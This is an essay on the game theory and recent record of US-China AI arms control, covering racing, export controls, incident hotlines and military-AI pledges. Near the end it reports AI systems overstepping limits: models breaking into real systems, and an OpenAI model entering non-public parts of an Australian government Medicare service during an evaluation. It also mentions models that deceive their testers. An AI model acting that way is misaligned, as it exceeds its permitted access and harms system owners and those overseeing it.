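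The race is also more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, as would be the case with accidents during AI development. If both sides' tests matter equally and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know their own capabilities choose a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's tests mattered, unless they would otherwise have had more safety than they needed. They choose less safety because each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution, while its rival gets part of the benefit.

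Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the race was close, and the first American satellite followed within four months. These cases show how beliefs about a rival affect haste. They are weaker evidence about shared danger, since a failed satellite launch threatened hardly anyone.

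The findings make the timing of disclosure important for an agreement on AI. If two states publish their capabilities before they have agreed on limits, and those capabilities turn out to be close, each state may cut corners on safety.

### Paying the follower in technology

An agreement could also be designed to keep the leader ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the follower gives up research and the leader shares its older discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

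In the model, research costs money, produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Each discovery brings lasting benefits. Any discovery may also be "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a permanent gain and the loser a permanent loss. Under the deal, the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the deal ends and both are free to race.

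How far behind the follower must be depends on the value of ordinary AI progress:

1. If the value is low, a follower that is far enough behind drops out, with or without a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect.
2. If the value is higher, the follower keeps researching however far behind it is. The leader will share only with a follower close enough to threaten it, and the follower will accept only if it isn't too close. This is the "Goldilocks" effect.
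3. If the value is very high, no gap allows a deal.

In one Goldilocks example, the deal works only when the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the follower would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. If the loser's penalty falls from 4 to 1 per period, the deal fails at every gap because the leader is no longer worried enough about losing to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of agreement easier.

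The deal can sometimes work without full verification. It holds for some parameter values in a variant of the model where the follower can do research in secret, and in another where the leader can hide its discoveries. Secret research isn't worthwhile if transformative AI is a long way off or if accidents are likely, because an accident would expose the follower. In both variants, at least one side can still check on the other.

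Sharing technology with a follower often works better than paying it to stay out of the race. A leader that pays pulls further ahead each year, until it no longer needs to pay. A follower that expects this refuses the money and races while it still can. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word.

But the follower accepts certain defeat in the race for transformative AI. It agrees because it would probably lose anyway and gets useful technology free in the meantime. China is unlikely to accept those terms if it believes the winner could dominate it, especially since the leader's obligations end as soon as it wins. The bargain is much better suited to states with little hope of winning than to a superpower a few months behind.

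### How far behind is China?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between three and eight months behind the best American ones. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 lagged by about eight months. In October, DeepSeek researchers put the company's lag at roughly three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

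Some accounts suggest a smaller gap. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat leading US models in tests of front-end coding. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance difference at about 3%, the lowest on record. A small difference in scores can still represent many months of work, particularly on tests that the best models have nearly mastered.

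Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, it never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in about 20. For a state that fears a rival's cyberattacks, this gap matters more than the one in coding.

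The length of the lag also depends on how analysts measure it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that matching a Chinese model to the nearest stronger American model understates the lag, while matching it to the nearest weaker one overstates it. Comparing trend lines avoids this problem but can hide a sudden jump, which Kimi K3 may have been. These methods also compare released models, whereas a breakout would use models that no outsider has tested.

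A lag of this size is consistent with both arguments. The United States has something to lose by accepting equal terms, but its lead is too short for it to be confident of winning.

### Export controls as a lead, an offer and a warning

Washington is also trying to change the gap. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to have a US licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power on these chips (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The threshold is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The News International.

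The best evidence that controls lengthen the lead comes from Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and may not release it until 2027.

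Chips are only part of the reason. American companies have become better at stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, and one source partly blamed this for Z.AI's delay. DeepSeek's researchers thought that losing distillation altogether could stretch their lag to nine months. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the chip controls for as long as it continues. Z.AI has also released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size. The controls probably slow China down, but it is too early to say by how much.

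A longer lead gives the follower more reason to want an agreement and the leader less. Slower research also delays any breakout. But Gan's model suggests that the United States would have less time to respond to a breakout if Chinese developers learn to manage without copying.

Washington could also use its chip controls as something to trade, and it has shown that it can loosen them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The November rule came days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi, as the deadline for a minerals deal approached (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). That timing is consistent with a bargaining tactic but doesn't prove one. Having loosened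 its policy in January and tightened it in November, Washington will also find it hard to convince Beijing that any concession would last. Because Washington can withdraw a licence, chips already in China would be a more credible offer.

Third, controls may persuade China that no deal is on offer. China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). If Beijing concludes that Washington will hold China back whatever it agrees to, it has no reason to accept limits.

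Beijing has not acted as if it had reached that conclusion. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures only if the United States persisted, and asked for a return to consultation. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. One meeting is weak evidence against the view that controls make talks impossible. The controls would do more harm if China saw them as permanent, so a leading state that wants to trade them away should say what it would accept in return.

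### Which other states have to join?

A pause between the United States and China also gives other states time to catch up. If the two leaders stop for five years, any state less than five years behind could reach the frontier before they restart, provided it has the chips and keeps up its pace. Copying existing models would make this quicker. Such a state could free-ride, benefiting from the lower risk while the United States and China held back. A longer pause therefore needs more states to join.

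Some outsiders may be closer to the frontier than governments thought. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Japanese as well as Chinese models had approached it faster than intelligence agencies expected. Computing power is also spreading, and even under Plan A, the United States and China would together have only 55% of the world's compute in 2040.

States are probably less willing to wait for safe technology when they have more competitors, as Stafford and colleagues suspect, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Two equally matched states each have an even chance if both wait. In the earlier example, they would wait if losing was up to a seventh as bad as a disaster. By the same reasoning, five equally matched states would wait only if losing was less than about an eleventh as bad.

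Only the states that have leading developers, control the supply of chips or host large data centres need to sign an agreement. A country that can't buy or make advanced chips in large numbers can't train a frontier model from scratch, whatever its policy.

Taiwan and the Netherlands have the strongest position in the chip supply chain, because of TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. The two superpowers would struggle to limit new chips without their help, and could use it to make building a rival cluster very hard for most outsiders. Countries that host data centres have a different kind of influence, because under a treaty they could admit inspectors or rent computing power to a state that wanted to hide a training run. The November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington sees a high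 risk of diversion to China. The News International reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for computing in Indonesia.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what weaker states can demand in return for joining an agreement. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The final text of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and inspections that would not hamper their economies. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the bargain they describe, though they acknowledge that historians dispute whether the United States intended it as a bargain.

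About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have done so. Security guarantees from allies explain part of that restraint. However, some research finds that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. This risk would be greater with AI, because a model that the leading state shares for medicine or business may also help the recipient build a stronger one. Giving access through a monitored service would be safer than handing over the model, but the leading state could cut it off at any time, so the recipient would be giving up its own research for access it might lose.

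Middle powers could also try to narrow or widen the gap between the superpowers. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a dangerous race can become safer if others help the follower catch up or help the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. They are right to caution against using this as a general guide, since a country that misjudged the gap could push the rivals into the most dangerous range. Stafford and colleagues think outsiders may do better to build institutions that reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a particularly risky system.

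## What have rival states agreed on AI, and do these conditions explain it?

The United States and China have agreed on a few brief measures for AI, none of which includes inspections. A state would lose little if its rival broke any of them, which is roughly what we would expect if the fear of cheating limits what rivals agree to. But politicians also like agreements that require nothing of them, so the measures need closer study before we can say that the fear of cheating explains them.

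### The record between Washington and Beijing

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account. China's account included the same point. They also called for care in developing military AI. They did not define human control or set up any way to check it. Their governments had held one round of talks on AI in Geneva that May, and did not hold a second before Biden left office.

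AI returned to the US-China agenda through trade talks. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry reported a first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, and Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports two results: a dialogue to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

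The American version, a White House fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The American and Chinese versions match closely, apart from the name of the technology.

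Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents call for an alert, or what the other side should do after receiving one, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November.

Two other results of the summit are relevant to AI. The governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

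### Did the November round take place?

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks.

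Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held the promised round. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention one. Xinhua reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It presents this as Xi's own appeal, but says both sides agreed on a general "action plan" for the relationship.

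Bessent described a more specific result, a pledge on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover every drone strike. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which an army could satisfy by having a general approve an invasion and leaving all later decisions to machines.

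Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into the definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how the military pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention the pledge, so it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation than as an agreed text.

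### Military declarations and the talks on autonomous weapons

Larger groups of states have tried to agree on military AI too, and the great powers have become less willing to sign. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, backed a more detailed text, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

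The UN talks on autonomous weapons have a more ambitious goal, which is to produce rules that could become binding. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single party can block a treaty. By the start of 2026, more than eight years of formal talks had produced guiding principles but no treaty. The negotiators' mandate ran until a review conference that November. Prospects for a treaty looked poor because the United States and Russia had both voted in late 2025 against a UN resolution that anticipated negotiations, although 156 states supported it.

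China has said it favours a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper, it limited the ban to systems that, among other things, act without any human intervention from start to finish and cannot be switched off. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by agreeing to the ban.

The two powers also disagree about where to negotiate. China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI. When asked in November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, his colleague Mao Ning said nobody should form closed, exclusive circles.

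### Do agreements cluster where cheating gains little?

Four questions help to explain which measures states accept: whether the harm is shared, what a state would gain by cheating, how much inspection the measure would need, and what that inspection would reveal. The table applies them to measures governments have agreed and to others they have only discussed, roughly in order of the gain from cheating. The ratings are judgements, and several are debatable.

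| Measure | Harm shared? | Gain from cheating | Inspection needed | What it would reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Yes | Small | Very intrusive, if anyone tried | Nuclear command systems | Agreed in 2024 |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Often | Small | None | Only what each side chooses to tell | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Keeping dangerous models from terrorists | Yes | Small for security, larger for business | Checks on developers | Weak points in models' safeguards | General pledge |
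| Joint safety research | Yes | Moderate | Light | Research methods | US expects some exchange |
| Humans involved in major military operations | Partly | Large in a fast war | Intrusive | War plans and weapons software | Announced by the US |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Mostly falls on the loser | Large | Intrusive | Weapons software | No treaty by early 2026 |
| Capability limits | Yes, if the danger is real | Large | Extensive | Computing and possibly models | Not agreed |
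| A verified pause | Yes, if the danger is real | Very large | The most extensive | Location and use of advanced chips | Not agreed |

As expected, both governments confirm the two measures at the top, and neither has accepted a limit on the technologies at the bottom, where a state that cheated could gain a lasting military advantage. A state can sign without much trust or any inspectors if its payoff from restraint alone (S) is only slightly below its payoff from mutual restraint (C).

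This is weak support, though, because there are only eight rows and anyone rating them already knows which measures governments accepted. The measures at the top also require very little of governments. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They warned that states comply easily with shallow agreements, so this compliance is little evidence of whether they could keep a deep one.

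A pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is shallow in this sense if both governments already intended to do so. The incident channel is slightly deeper, because a government might otherwise keep quiet about an embarrassing failure.

### Cases that fit badly

Two rivals agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons even though verifying it would require inspecting nuclear command systems, which no nuclear power would allow. They probably agreed because neither needs to verify the other's compliance. A state that lets software launch its missiles endangers itself first, so keeping humans in control is close to its best choice whatever its rival does.

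Keeping people in control of nuclear launch is not quite a dominant strategy, because a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want some automation to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, which could pass the power to launch to a small crew in a bunker. People still made the final decision, so the appeal of automation seems to have limits.

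China's choice of forum is harder to explain from the payoffs. In September 2024 it declined to endorse the Seoul text, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi accepted much the same principle in a meeting with Biden. Neither the shared harm nor the gain from cheating had changed. China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, or it may have wanted to make this concession to Washington and get some credit for it.

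The A Coruña declaration presents the opposite problem. It was not binding and had no inspectors, so a signatory could have ignored it with few consequences. If governments signed whenever cheating by others did little harm, both powers should have signed, but neither did. Perhaps they expected their own lawyers and allies to hold them to the text, which would have made signing more constraining than it seemed. Or they may have disliked the forum.

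The incident channel is also easier to cheat on than it first appears. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the more Americans stress a hotline's importance, the more resolve China can show by not answering. A state could also report a deliberate cyberattack as an accident and gain a few days while the victim investigates. The lack of agreed thresholds makes both easier. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

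These problems make the channel less useful, but probably not worse than having no channel. A victim can ignore a suspicious alert and respond as it would have without one. The danger would be greater if governments came to treat silence as proof of hostile intent.

### Shared research and terrorists

Joint safety research seems like the logical next step, because both countries benefit if either finds a better way to detect a model that deceives its testers, and neither has to reveal its weapons. But a state could take its partner's results and withhold its own, and some results would also help it build more capable systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could slow even those.

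The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would be a modest start. Methods for testing a model are usually less sensitive than the model itself, though a list of dangerous abilities to test for could also guide someone who wanted to build them. China's summary of the September agreement did not mention the exchange, so Beijing may see the dialogue's purpose more narrowly.

It is more puzzling that the leaders have agreed only in general terms to prevent misuse, without specifically agreeing to keep dangerous models from terrorists. Neither government would gain much if a terrorist group obtained a model that could help it make a biological weapon, and both might suffer.

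The reason may be that a serious rule would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. A developer cannot recall a model once it has published it for anyone to run, so the rule would have to restrict the release of the most capable open models, and open release has won Chinese companies many users abroad. Beijing might reasonably suspect that Washington wanted the rule for commercial reasons. Bessent did not ease that suspicion when he told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

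A narrower rule could avoid some of this. Each government could require its developers to test before release whether their models help people make biological weapons, using methods the two governments had shared, and to withhold only the models that failed. The governments would still dispute where to set the failing mark, but that dispute would be smaller than one over open models in general.

Capability limits and a pause score badly on three of the four questions, and the answer to the fourth, on shared harm, depends on whether both governments believe in the danger. Nothing either government agreed to in 2026 shows whether they could manage such measures, because a hotline requires neither chip registers nor inspectors.

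### Domestic politics, companies and personal rapport

Weisiger suggests that modern arms control is thin because leaders don't feel the consequences of going without it. It took the Cuban missile crisis to make leaders recognize the danger of nuclear war, and nothing comparable has happened since. Near misses may not be enough, as he doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control.

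The September channel on AI followed a summer in which several American developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems. Those incidents may have helped officials see why a hotline would be useful, and they were mild enough that a hotline looked sufficient. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence that the incidents caused the agreement.

Domestic politics is another motive. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) said Trump went to Shenzhen to improve his standing after his party lost control of Congress. The day he met Xi, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply.

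A small addition to the payoffs shows what such motives can explain. Suppose a leader gains b in popularity by announcing an agreement. Signing and complying is then worth C + b, and signing and cheating T + b. The gain b appears on both sides, so it gives the leader a reason to sign but no reason to comply. (Voters who punish a leader caught cheating would change this, but they would first have to find out, and to care.)

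A government that wants a measure to work, rather than only to announce it, should therefore go on to appoint staff, define what counts as an incident and run a drill. Two months after the September summit, neither government had announced any of these steps for the AI channel. Officials may be working on them in private, and two months is not long for a new arrangement between rivals. So far, the evidence fits an agreement made for show about as well as one made for security.

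Opposition at home can also make deeper agreements harder. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an arms control agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the three-way Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment". He was not talking about AI, but his reaction suggests how an opposition party might respond to a deal that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

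It is harder to judge how much the personal relationship between Trump and Xi matters. They met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for December. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

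Rapport probably explains when the leaders made an agreement better than it explains what they put in it. If rapport were the main cause, they should have agreed on difficult subjects as well as easy ones, and they did not. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. George Chen of The Asia Group, whom Ng interviewed, expected the two sides to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and regarded AI and chips as contentious. Xi also reached an undemanding agreement on AI with Biden, a president with a very different manner.

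It may also make an agreement fragile, if officials treat it as a favour between two men. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis in September on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make stability last. Such contacts would be the right remedy, provided the officials actually meet.

Company influence could have produced the same record as strategic caution, because companies would rather their governments agreed to a hotline than to a cap on training. Washington's chip controls keep cutting into American chipmakers' sales, which is evidence that chipmakers don't decide policy. But American developers of AI models benefit when their Chinese competitors lack chips, so the controls don't rule out their influence. The record is too thin to show how much companies shaped it.

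### How far is a state one player?

Game theory usually treats a state as a single player with one set of payoffs, but in the US, Treasury Secretary Bessent speaks for the AI dialogue while the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. According to AsiaOne, Bessent spoke of differences with the commerce secretary over those rules, then later played down the disagreement. If Chinese officials hear one department offer cooperation and see another restrict Chinese companies, they have to guess which one reflects American intentions.

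Private developers complicate matters further because restraint brings them different gains and losses. In the earlier stag hunt, C is 3.2, T is 2.5, R is 1.0 and S is 0.6. Suppose each government loses k in political support when it holds back its own companies. This loss lowers C and S, its payoffs from restraint, but does not change T or R.

| Political cost of restraint (k) | C | T | R | S | Game between the governments |
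|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Stag hunt |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.9 | Deadlock |

The changes come when k passes 0.7 and 2.2. Even in the last row, both countries as a whole would do better with mutual restraint, because k is a loss only to those in office. A rival can't fix this by being more trustworthy. Someone would have to reduce k at home, for instance by compensating the companies or convincing voters that restraint is worthwhile.

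If voters want tighter rules on AI, a government gains rather than loses support by holding its companies back, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Trump seems to judge the politics differently. BigGo Finance reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that tried to control and suppress AI.

Private control of AI can also limit how quickly governments warn each other through an incident channel. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing until it learned of the intrusion. Even a fast hotline would save little time if a company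 took two months to notice and report a problem.

An incident channel needs a domestic rule that makes developers report serious incidents to their own government quickly. Without such a rule, a government may deny an intrusion in good faith and look dishonest when the developer later admits it.

How well the assumption that a state acts as a single player works depends on what the measure controls. Governments can act as one player over advanced chips, because few companies make them and exporters need licences. The American rule on remote access extends that control to data centres abroad. Governments have much less control over what a model does once a company has trained it, and almost none over an open model that thousands of people have already copied. A government can therefore largely keep a promise to limit computing power, but it may be unable to keep even a sincere pledge about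 how every model in the country will behave.
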